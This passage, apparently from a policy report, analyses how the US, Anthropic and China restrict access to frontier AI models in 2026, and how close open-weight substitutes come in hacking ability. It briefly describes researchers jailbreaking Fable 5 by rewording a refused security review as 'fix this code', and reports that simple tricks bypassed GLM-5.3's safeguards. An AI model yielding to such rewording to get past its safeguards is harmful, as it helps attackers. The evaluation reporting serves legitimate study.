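By December 2026 there was still no public agreement giving the G7 countries or other allies a general right to access restricted American models. Most foreign organisations that want Mythos now have to apply to Anthropic, which checks them one at a time.

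Anthropic widened selective access in stages. On 21 August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for scanning software and suggesting repairs. It also said it would expand its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security workers versions of Claude that refuse fewer requests (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It also merged Project Glasswing into the programme, as the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) reports. Until then only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

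Anthropic offers access to Mythos in three tiers. The security team of a bank in Madrid, for example, could apply for the lowest, Defense Access, to watch for attacks, respond to break-ins and analyse malicious software. Individual researchers can also apply for this tier. To test the bank's own systems by attacking them, the team would need Red Team Access, for which only organisations can apply. The third tier is called Specialized Access. At higher tiers, Claude blocks fewer requests, but Anthropic checks applicants' identity and security more strictly.

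The bank also has to let Anthropic keep data about its use of the model. This helps Anthropic investigate misuse, but a bank may find it hard to accept because the data could reveal weaknesses in its defences. Members of the lowest tier have until 15 December 2026 to switch to a login method that resists phishing and to stop using API keys, since a stolen key could let an outsider use a model that Anthropic had approved only for the bank.

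Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Organisations can apply for it through the Cyber Verification Program or a similar programme for the life sciences, and large business customers can also get it through Claude Security, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an entry in a software directory. It costs the same as Fable 5.2, so the main obstacle is approval rather than price. On 30 November, Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in US public bodies through GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud for US government work (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)).

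For the bank in Madrid, this is a clear improvement on June. It can apply without asking the Spanish government to raise the matter at a summit, and if Anthropic approves it, its tier is supposed to include future models. Anthropic's ordinary rules on location and ownership presumably still apply, so a Chinese-owned bank in Madrid would be unlikely to be approved. It is less clear how much influence US officials have over foreign applications. They could also ask Anthropic to keep its next model in the United States for the first few weeks, as they did with the British testers in September, and the bank's approval would not exempt it.

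## China's controls on foreign and Chinese models

Anthropic refuses to serve users in China. Even if it reversed that policy, Chinese rules would prevent it from simply opening Claude to the public there. China also has its own frontier model companies, so its government can try to control who uses their models abroad. In the summer of 2026, officials were reportedly considering this.

### Registration before release

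The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion, which in practice means any general chatbot, must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

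The assessment is partly a political test. The measures require content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid incitement to overthrow the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company tests its model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. The second test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

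Under the same standard, companies that build on someone else's model must choose a registered one. A start-up in Shanghai therefore couldn't lawfully launch a public tutoring app built on GPT, even if OpenAI were willing to sell to it.

The CAC can have rule-breaking foreign services blocked through the Great Firewall, the national filtering system. Many people get past it with a VPN, but this may be getting harder. Leaked documents indicate that the filters can now recognise which VPN a person is using, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). The CAC also targets intermediaries. In 2024 it punished several website operators for offering ChatGPT without authorisation, according to TechEdt's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*.

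### What businesses may do

The 2023 measures don't apply to companies, universities and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This probably explains why ByteDance can buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft for its own work, while nobody can sell a public chatbot in China that runs on them.

The exemption covers only the 2023 measures. Sending a prompt to a server in Singapore transfers data out of China, and above a certain volume the sender needs a security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate. Shao Shiwei, who heads the criminal department of a Shanghai law firm, discusses these duties in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report in 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly). She says platforms selling access to many models have no fully compliant way to include foreign ones, because Claude and GPT have no lawful agents in mainland China. Microsoft's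 sales don't really contradict her, since its customers are established companies buying for their own use.

Yet China Mobile, a state-owned company, openly advertises foreign models. Its platform MoMA offers more than 300 Chinese and foreign models to government and business customers, according to Ji Yan, one of the company's experts, in *热点回应丨如何甄别靠谱的“AI中转站”* (杨, 2026). Ji doesn't name the foreign models but promises that customers' data stays inside the system. The foreign models are therefore probably open-weight ones, such as Meta's Llama, that China Mobile runs on its own machines. If so, officials object less to a model's foreign origin than to a foreign company running the service and receiving the data.

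### The action against relay services in 2026

Relay services in China resell access to American models without registration or permission from anyone. In May 2026, the operator of a Shanghai service announced that he was closing it. Police had held him for 37 days on suspicion of illegally obtaining access to models. That is generally the longest they can hold a suspect before prosecutors decide on an arrest. He was out on bail and expected a conviction.

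Shao says a relay operator who gets around a foreign provider's login checks or location limits may be guilty of breaking into a computer system under Chinese criminal law. She thinks an operator with 10,000 users and a monthly turnover of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) could face three to seven years in prison. Chinese police can therefore end up enforcing Anthropic's controls for keeping Chinese users out. Another operator told the magazine that relaying itself is legal, but that methods such as using stolen credit cards are criminal.

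On 8 June, 国家安全部 (2026), the Ministry of State Security, warned of resold data and fake models on relay services. It also warned that some services plant malicious code on customers' devices, and that some send data abroad without the required assessment, which could expose personal information, business secrets or even state secrets.

The ministry did not tell people to stop using foreign models. It advised them to choose authorised platforms and remove sensitive details first.

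Reports of a wider police action followed in early August. According to 大纪元's *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026), several relay services had stopped or reduced their connections to GPT, Claude and other foreign models. One operator wrote in a group chat that Hangzhou police had summoned and disciplined him and given him a deadline to drop platforms without the relevant business licences.

The evidence for the Hangzhou case is thin. It consists of screenshots that circulated online, and the outlet reporting it is the Chinese edition of The Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by followers of Falun Gong, which China bans. But the operator's story fits the ministry's complaint about unqualified operators. It also fits what another operator told China News Weekly in June, that his supplier would now deal only with resellers who had an internet business licence. If the screenshots are genuine, police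 cited missing licences, not the models' nationality.

There is no official count of closures. People in the trade estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the relay services they could find online had disappeared within three months of the first signs of a crackdown in May, according to 钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an August column on the technology site TMTPost. Police did not shut down all of them. Some operators fled when they saw others arrested, and others closed because American providers had banned their accounts. Relay services are also short-lived in normal times. The column cites a security team that rechecked a group of them after six months and found that more than 70 percent of the addresses no longer worked. At a steady rate, that would be about 45 percent in three months. If the team's sample was typical, the crackdown noticeably sped up the closures, but many of these services would have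 disappeared anyway.

The trade was still easy to find in the autumn. The Information reported that six of the roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, were selling access to American models, as retold in 안 (2026), *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*.

A much larger campaign ran at the same time. By early September the CAC had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The security ministry had mentioned the campaign in its June warning, according to the state broadcaster's *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (王, 2026), but Xinhua doesn't list relay services among the targets, so the totals don't show how many of them closed.

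### Limits on exports of Chinese models

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology as well as goods. It treats giving a controlled item to a foreign person as an export, much like the American deemed-export rule. The government keeps a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission.

The government can extend this catalogue quickly. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added technology for recommending content to individual users. ByteDance then needed Chinese approval to sell the software that made TikTok popular. The same update added AI technology for interacting with users, including "interactive understanding". Officials could try to apply that entry to a chatbot's weights. It is as doubtful as under US law that the controls would cover a chatbot's answers to a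 foreigner.

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. According to the story, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Ministry was reportedly leading the talks.

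Reuters relied on anonymous sources and described talks, not a decision. The motive is easier to guess. The Straits Times mentions concern about American models such as Mythos, and Lutnick's order of 12 June came during the month of meetings. Trivium China, a research firm, thinks Beijing saw Washington working with American companies to control dangerous models and wanted a similar power. That seems right, though officials may also have wanted to stop foreign competitors from learning from Chinese work.

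A limit on hosted models would be fairly simple to apply because Chinese services commonly register users by phone number, and Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity documents. In response to a cyberattack in January 2025, DeepSeek temporarily accepted new registrations only from people with mainland numbers. A company under an order like Lutnick's could apply the same restriction to existing accounts and keep serving most people in China, which Anthropic could not do for Americans. The restriction would still let in foreigners who live in China, because they have Chinese numbers too.

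Foreign access to published weights is harder to limit. Once a Chinese company puts a model online for Chinese developers to download, one of them can pass it to a foreigner. To prevent this, Beijing would have to stop the company from publishing the weights at all, which would also take them away from universities and start-ups in China. Beijing could instead let companies publish smaller models but require them to offer their best ones only as hosted services. Any of these limits could raise costs for foreign businesses that use cheap Chinese models, and the Chinese companies would lose customers.

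Companies have also set their own limits on where their models can be used. Tencent released several of its Hunyuan models with downloadable weights under a licence that excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The likely reason is regulation in those places, as with Meta's restriction on Llama 4 in the EU, rather than an instruction from the Chinese government.

### Who is keeping American models out of China

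Some people attribute the use of Chinese models in China to American companies' restrictions, which they say left customers with no alternative. One way to test this is to consider what would change if American providers lifted all their restrictions while Chinese rules stayed the same.

| User | Position in late 2026 | If American restrictions ended |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up in Shanghai building a public app | OpenAI and Anthropic refuse it, and Chinese rules require a registered model | It would still need a Chinese model |
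| Programmer in Shanghai using AI for work | OpenAI and Anthropic refuse, and the Great Firewall gets in the way | Could buy access honestly, but might still need a VPN |
| Large technology company in Beijing | Can buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, but not Claude | Would gain Claude, subject to Chinese data rules |
| Chinese-owned firm in Singapore | Anthropic refuses it, and OpenAI supplies some such firms | Would gain Claude and more certain access to GPT |

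American denial makes almost no difference to the start-up while the Chinese rules are in force, and repealing those rules wouldn't make OpenAI sell to it. Either barrier is enough to keep GPT out of a lawful public app, so neither can be singled out as the cause.

The American restrictions matter more for programmers. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that Chinese developers keep looking for American models because those models write better code. Many put their data at risk by using relay services to get access. If OpenAI and Anthropic sold to them directly, many would probably pay, unless Beijing blocked the service or cracked down on its users.

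Many developers may also prefer Chinese models for their price. OpenRouter is an American platform that sells access to models from many companies, including American ones. In the first week of June 2026, Chinese models handled about 39 percent of its tokens (14.2 trillion of 36.1 trillion), according to figures in China News Weekly. Some of OpenRouter's customers may be in China, but denial of access to American models is unlikely to explain all of that share.

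The claim that US denial alone explains the use of Chinese models in China is therefore wrong for public apps and too strong for most other uses. Dates could help separate the causes, because the registration rules began in August 2023, OpenAI's block in July 2024 and the arrests of relay operators in 2026. A jump in programmers' spending on Chinese models after August 2026 would suggest that Chinese police action was the cause. But Anthropic was closing suspicious accounts in the same months, which could also explain the jump.

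### Beijing's case for openness and for control

The Chinese government argues for open access on the grounds of fairness between countries. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, President Xi Jinping argued that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. He opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries.

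China justifies its controls on grounds of security and public order. The security ministry worries about secrets leaving the country, and the CAC wants to curb misuse while fostering what Xinhua calls "healthy and orderly development". In his initiative, Xi connects the two positions by asking companies that sell AI abroad to respect each country's sovereignty and obey its laws. On this view, a government may decide what enters its own territory but should not stop other countries from developing AI.

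The position is coherent, but the security argument doesn't support all of the controls. Worries about data leaving the country justify rules on sending prompts to Singapore, but not a political test for a foreign open-weight model that runs in a Shanghai data centre and sends nothing abroad. Chinese officials would answer that unrest is a security matter too, and anyone who rejects that premise will see the test as censorship.

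Export limits like those reported in July would be harder for Beijing to defend. A hospital in Nairobi could lose access to a Chinese model because of a foreign government's security concerns, and Xi's initiative objects to Washington restricting access for that reason. Chinese officials could say that the most dangerous models are an exception, but Lutnick gave much the same reason for his order in June.

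## When cutting off a country gives leverage

The US government has cut allies off from American models, and Beijing is reportedly considering limits on Chinese ones. The leverage either government gains depends mainly on what the country it cuts off can use instead. In 2026 the alternative was usually a Chinese open-weight model, about four to seven months behind the leading American models at hacking, the ability that worried governments most. A gap of that size can hurt a country's cyber defenders, but it gives little leverage over a government that can wait.

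### Chokepoints and surveillance

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the standard theory in a 2019 paper, *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks such as banking and the internet tend to run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut opponents off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or monitor what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

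Woodward and Rogoyski, who apply the theory to frontier AI, describe the June order as "a chokepoint being closed". They say that the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier models, and that no other country has produced any of the 50 highest-ranked models. Washington has authority over the American companies, and Howard Lutnick exercised it with a single letter.

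The comparison with SWIFT is weaker when it comes to replacing the hub. A bank that loses SWIFT can't just buy better software, because the banks it wants to pay are still on SWIFT. But a hospital that loses Claude can switch to another model that is good enough, even if no other hospital uses it.

Surveillance works well with hosted models because the provider receives every request. This let Anthropic report on a Moonshot customer who was probably linked to the Chinese army. The US government doesn't automatically see this traffic, but to get the June order lifted, Anthropic promised to tell officials quickly about serious misuse and to show them its threat reports early. The settlement ended the ban on foreigners and gave Washington more information about how they use Claude.

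A provider can't watch users it has cut off, so the two effects work against each other. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards informal channels, offshore providers and local copies, where audits are rare. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is only indirect evidence about countries, because the bans were imposed by employers. The relay market, where resellers sell access to models, is more direct evidence. When a student in Beijing buys Claude through a reseller, Anthropic still sees the request but no longer knows who sent it.

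### What the denier wants

A government or company might cut off a country to slow a rival, extract a concession or prevent a particular misuse, and these aims have different requirements.

A cut-off meant to slow a rival has to stay in place for a long time, and if it works, the rival falls months further behind. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly estimated that it could fall nine months behind if it lost all access to distillation.

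Cutting off a country can win a concession only if the target knows what the denier wants and believes that giving in will restore access. In the main cases, no denier publicly asked a foreign government for anything in return for a model. The closest example of such an exchange is the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In return it got a framework for a huge AI campus with American chips, which are much harder to replace than access to a chatbot.

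The concessions the June order extracted came from Anthropic. The company was an ideal target because only one government could lift the order, Anthropic had no substitute for that government's permission, and it had good reason to think a deal would end the ban. Foreign customers had nothing to offer and no part in the deal.

To prevent misuse, the denier only has to stop dangerous users long enough for someone to fix the problem, without winning a concession or creating a lasting lag. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the June order had this purpose, and that Europeans were wrong to call it a "kill switch" aimed at them. He considers the other laws Washington might have used to take the models down for everyone. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act mainly makes companies fill defence orders, and no agency can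 recall an AI model as regulators can recall a drug. He says export control, which distinguishes people by nationality, was the strongest tool immediately available.

Christakis's account of the motive is convincing, and it fits the officials' earlier request that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 for everyone. But a company in Lyon that lost the model had the same reason to look for another supplier, regardless of Washington's motive. Christakis accepts that Europe's dependence is real.

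The order did little to prevent misuse either. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, points out that the order left GPT-5.5, a model with broadly the same abilities, on sale. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes how researchers jailbroke Fable 5. When it refused to review some code for security problems, they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Security teams make that request every day, so it is hard to block for attackers without also blocking it for defenders.

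### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases. China's registration rules are included for comparison, because they keep foreign models out of China rather than denying Chinese models to other countries.

| | OpenAI's block, July 2024 | Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Selective access to Mythos, 2026 | China's registration rules, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
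| **Who decided** | OpenAI | Anthropic | US Commerce Department | Anthropic, increasingly with US officials | Chinese government |
| **Aim** | OpenAI gave no specific reason | Prevent misuse and slow rivals | Prevent misuse | Give defenders a head start | Control content and public services |
| **Line drawn** | Origin of the traffic | Majority ownership | Nationality, in practice everyone | Approved organisations | Services for the public in mainland China |
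| **Notice** | About two weeks | None | 90 minutes, according to Anthropic | Little or none | Published rules |
| **Way of appeal** | None known | Private arbitration | Licence application, court or negotiation | None published | No known case by a US provider |
| **Leakage** | High, through Azure, proxies and resellers | High, through resellers and fake accounts | None known, but other models could do similar work | One suspected case, never confirmed | VPNs and relay services |
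| **Cost to the decider** | Unknown loss of sales | Low hundreds of millions of dollars, by its own estimate | Allies' trust and American defenders' tools | Delayed sales and friction with allies | Chinese programmers lose better tools |
| **Result** | Large companies bought from Microsoft | Some subsidiaries could buy from competitors | Promises from Anthropic, ban lifted after 18 days | About five months before a similar open-weight model | GPT and Claude stay out of lawful public apps |

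How much leverage a cutoff gives depends a good deal on the number of suppliers. OpenAI's block had little effect on ByteDance because Microsoft sold it the same models, and a subsidiary that failed Anthropic's test could try OpenAI. A company can protect its own model, but it can't deny a country frontier AI while its competitors keep selling. The US government can restrict all American providers at once, though in June it chose to restrict only one.

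Leakage was lowest where Anthropic checked every organisation before giving it access. This only works for a small group, because nobody could vet hundreds of millions of users this way.

A target will concede only if it also believes that restored access will last. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the June controls. In September, American officials asked two companies to withhold new models from British government testers, although Britain had broken no agreement. An ally in that position has no clear condition to meet, so the threat gives it more reason to find another supplier than to change its policy.

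The target may also be able to retaliate. *Making China the elephant in the room* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that European governments at the G7 summit were worried about both American AI and Chinese minerals. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Osmonbekov that President Macron was trying to play China off against the United States. Europe also has a chokepoint in ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in the lithography machines used to make advanced chips. American AI companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. These sources of leverage did not stop the June order, which officials issued in an afternoon, but they would matter in a dispute that lasted a year.

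### How good the substitutes are

The best test of a substitute is the joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities by British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, soon after the June order, and the assessment was published a week later.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model for hacking, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

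The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did. They ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and its overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if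 someone told it to and gave it access.

TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. A country that had lost Mythos 5 in June could therefore have run Kimi K3 from late summer, but it would have been clearly worse than Mythos 5 at finding and testing serious flaws.

Testers estimate how long the American advantage lasts by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model has just matched. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026 with 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the networks. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 equal to a model from February 2026 at hacking and to one from December 2025 in overall ability.

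Newer comparisons give similar lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model matched the June version of Mythos on three new simulated networks. Epoch AI has estimated the lag in general ability, and so has a forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks.

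| Who estimated it | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | About 4 to release, 5 to published weights |
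| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The last two rows suggest that the smaller estimates may be too low. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so a private test is probably more reliable. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underrated them.

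A cut-off hurts a country most just after the leading models make a large jump, because a short lag can then mean a large difference in ability. In the spring of 2026, the leading closed models made some of the biggest jumps in hacking that UK AISI had seen. Kimi K3 was only months behind, but the jumps happened in those months, so it failed on all 41 flaws in a test where the leaders succeeded on about half.

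The advantage then wears off. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could.

Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. Withholding Mythos from the public therefore gave defenders roughly five months. The delay makes a big difference only if they repair flaws during that time, and repairs were already far behind.

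The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest attacks. Distillation requires a developer to collect another model's answers, so restricted access may have slowed the copying, though not for long.

For most work, the gap between frontier models and cheaper ones hardly matters. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla compared using a frontier model for everyday tasks to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. In UK AISI's tests, one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. A ministry that uses AI to summarise letters would barely notice a cut-off. The denier's leverage comes from the small share of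 work that needs the best model, such as finding unknown flaws in a power company's software. That share doesn't disappear because, as the newsletter Interconnects argues, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

### Running or training a national model

Many governments can afford to run someone else's model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility serving open-weight or licensed models to ministries and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million more. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But a small country may lack the hardware to run the best open-weight models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together for Kimi K3.

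Almost no one can train a frontier model. The cost of hardware and energy for a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five megawatts. Training also requires researchers, whom the leading companies pay extremely well.

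Matching an old model is much easier. Better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $400 million in computing today would cost about $50 million in two years. The country would then own a model as good as today's best, but two years behind the leaders. A Chinese open-weight model would probably be better, and it would be free to download.

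National programmes also tend to replace one form of dependence with another. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70 percent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The European Union wants to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but it will import the chips. The US government has stronger legal authority over chips than over answers from a hosted model, so a government that buys American chips to avoid relying on American models may be more exposed to a US cutoff.

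Open-weight models carry political risks too. In July 2026, reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models drew protests from start-ups and then from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from publishing their best weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained and enough computing power to run them. These copies protect a country against restrictions by either government, though they become more outdated every month.

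### What sudden loss does

The best evidence on the effects of suddenly losing access comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly GitHub output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, which probably explains part of the recovery.

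Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), followed more than 36,000 users and found more mixed results. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers got slower at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Both papers measure the effects of losing a 2023 chatbot. By June 2026, companies had built frontier models into their production systems, and some of those systems stopped mid-task when Fable 5 went offline. But the companies also had more models to switch to than the Italians did.

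### A worked example

Suppose a country loses the best American models for good, and its users switch to a substitute six months behind, though half of their use still reaches the American models through resellers or foreign offices. The substitute's makers close the gap by a quarter of a month every month, so they catch up after 24 months.

Over those two years the substitute is three months behind on average. Half of the country's AI use is unaffected, so the average lag across all use is a month and a half. Over 24 months that adds up to a total harm of 36 "lag-months", where one lag-month means that all of the country's AI use is one month behind for one month.

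If the starting gap is g months, the leaking share is L and the substitute closes s months of the gap each month, the total harm is (1 − L) × g² ÷ 2s. The gap is squared because a wider gap does more harm each month and takes longer to close.

| Assumption changed | Starting gap | Leaking share | Gain per month | Months to catch up | Total harm in lag-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 50% | 0.25 | 24 | 36 |
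| Substitute gains twice as fast | 6 months | 50% | 0.5 | 12 | 18 |
| More leakage | 6 months | 80% | 0.25 | 24 | 14.4 |
| Half the starting gap | 3 months | 50% | 0.25 | 12 | 9 |

Halving the gap between the substitutes and frontier models removes three-quarters of the harm of being cut off, while doubling the speed of catching up removes half. The quality of the substitutes therefore matters a great deal. UK AISI's estimate of the gap has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7, which suggests that denial now gives less leverage.

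The numbers are invented. In reality, models improve in jumps, and a month of lag does more harm to a hospital under attack than to an advertising agency. The substitute may also never catch up. Open-weight models have stayed some months behind the frontier for years, and if that continues, a cut-off does modest harm every month it lasts.

### When repeated denial weakens the denier

If the first cut-off lasts only 18 days, like the one in June, but persuades the country to start backing a substitute, it does about 1.8 lag-months of harm under the same assumptions. A year later, the gap has shrunk from six months to three. If the denier then cuts the country off for good, the harm comes to 9 lag-months instead of 36, so the brief first cut-off has reduced the denier's future threat by three-quarters.

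Woodward and Rogoyski write that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." Their advice to governments would speed up the exit. They recommend that important services be able to use two suppliers, preferably one in each producer state, and fall back on an open-weight model run domestically. They also recommend that staff practise switching. A country that followed this advice would still lose something in a cut-off, but much less than in June 2026.

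There is some evidence that governments are moving this way. RUSI mentions the European Commission's plans for technological sovereignty and a British group, including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock, that wants to build a national frontier model. Such programmes take longer than a fortnight to plan, so the June order can't have started them, but it gave their supporters a good argument. In the short run, several European governments moved closer to Washington, asking for access to Mythos and joining an American supply-chain effort.

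Washington also loses more future leverage by cutting off allies than by cutting off China. Chinese developers were already trying to catch up as fast as their chips allowed, so another American restriction gave them little extra reason to hurry. European and Asian allies, however, had been content to rent American models. The June order affected allies most, because Anthropic already refused to serve China.

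Allies that leave may also turn to China. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Beijing deliberately uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent, and compared their spread to that of cheap Huawei network equipment. The comparison is only partly right, because Beijing can't switch off a model that a company in Jakarta has already downloaded. But it could withhold the next one, or raise the price of hosted services once customers rely on them.

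Woodward and Rogoyski argue that controls on models which fail slowly still do damage while they last. They are replying to the objection that a government can simply wait if a substitute arrives within months, which would make the controls futile and the fear of dependence exaggerated. Their strongest point is that a ban can leave attackers with nearly the best tools and defenders without them. Criminals and foreign spies can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, or get into commercial accounts under false names, while a hospital or power company in an allied country obeys the ban.

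Weak defenders often need basic security more than better AI. Recorded attacks have mostly exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, and a poor country almost certainly gets more protection from fixing those than from training a model. This further limits what a supplier can gain by withholding a model.

### Encryption and satellite navigation

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, though Americans could use it freely at home. Federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann after his popular email encryption program spread abroad, but they couldn't recall the copies. The controls failed, and most were gone by 2000.

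Cody takes this as a warning about AI, because a trained model is also a file that anyone can send in seconds. That is true of open-weight models but not of Fable 5, since Anthropic's foreign customers never receive the file, and a thief who stole it would still need expensive chips to run it. A copied model also falls behind within a year, whereas a good encryption program from 1995 was still useful in 2000. Controls on hosted models can therefore work for longer than the encryption controls did, but only while no comparable model is free to download.

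Satellite navigation is a closer match for a hosted AI service. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia revived its own system (GLONASS), and China and Europe built theirs (BeiDou and Galileo), at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that Europe built Galileo even after decades of alliance with Washington, because no American assurance was ever fully credible.

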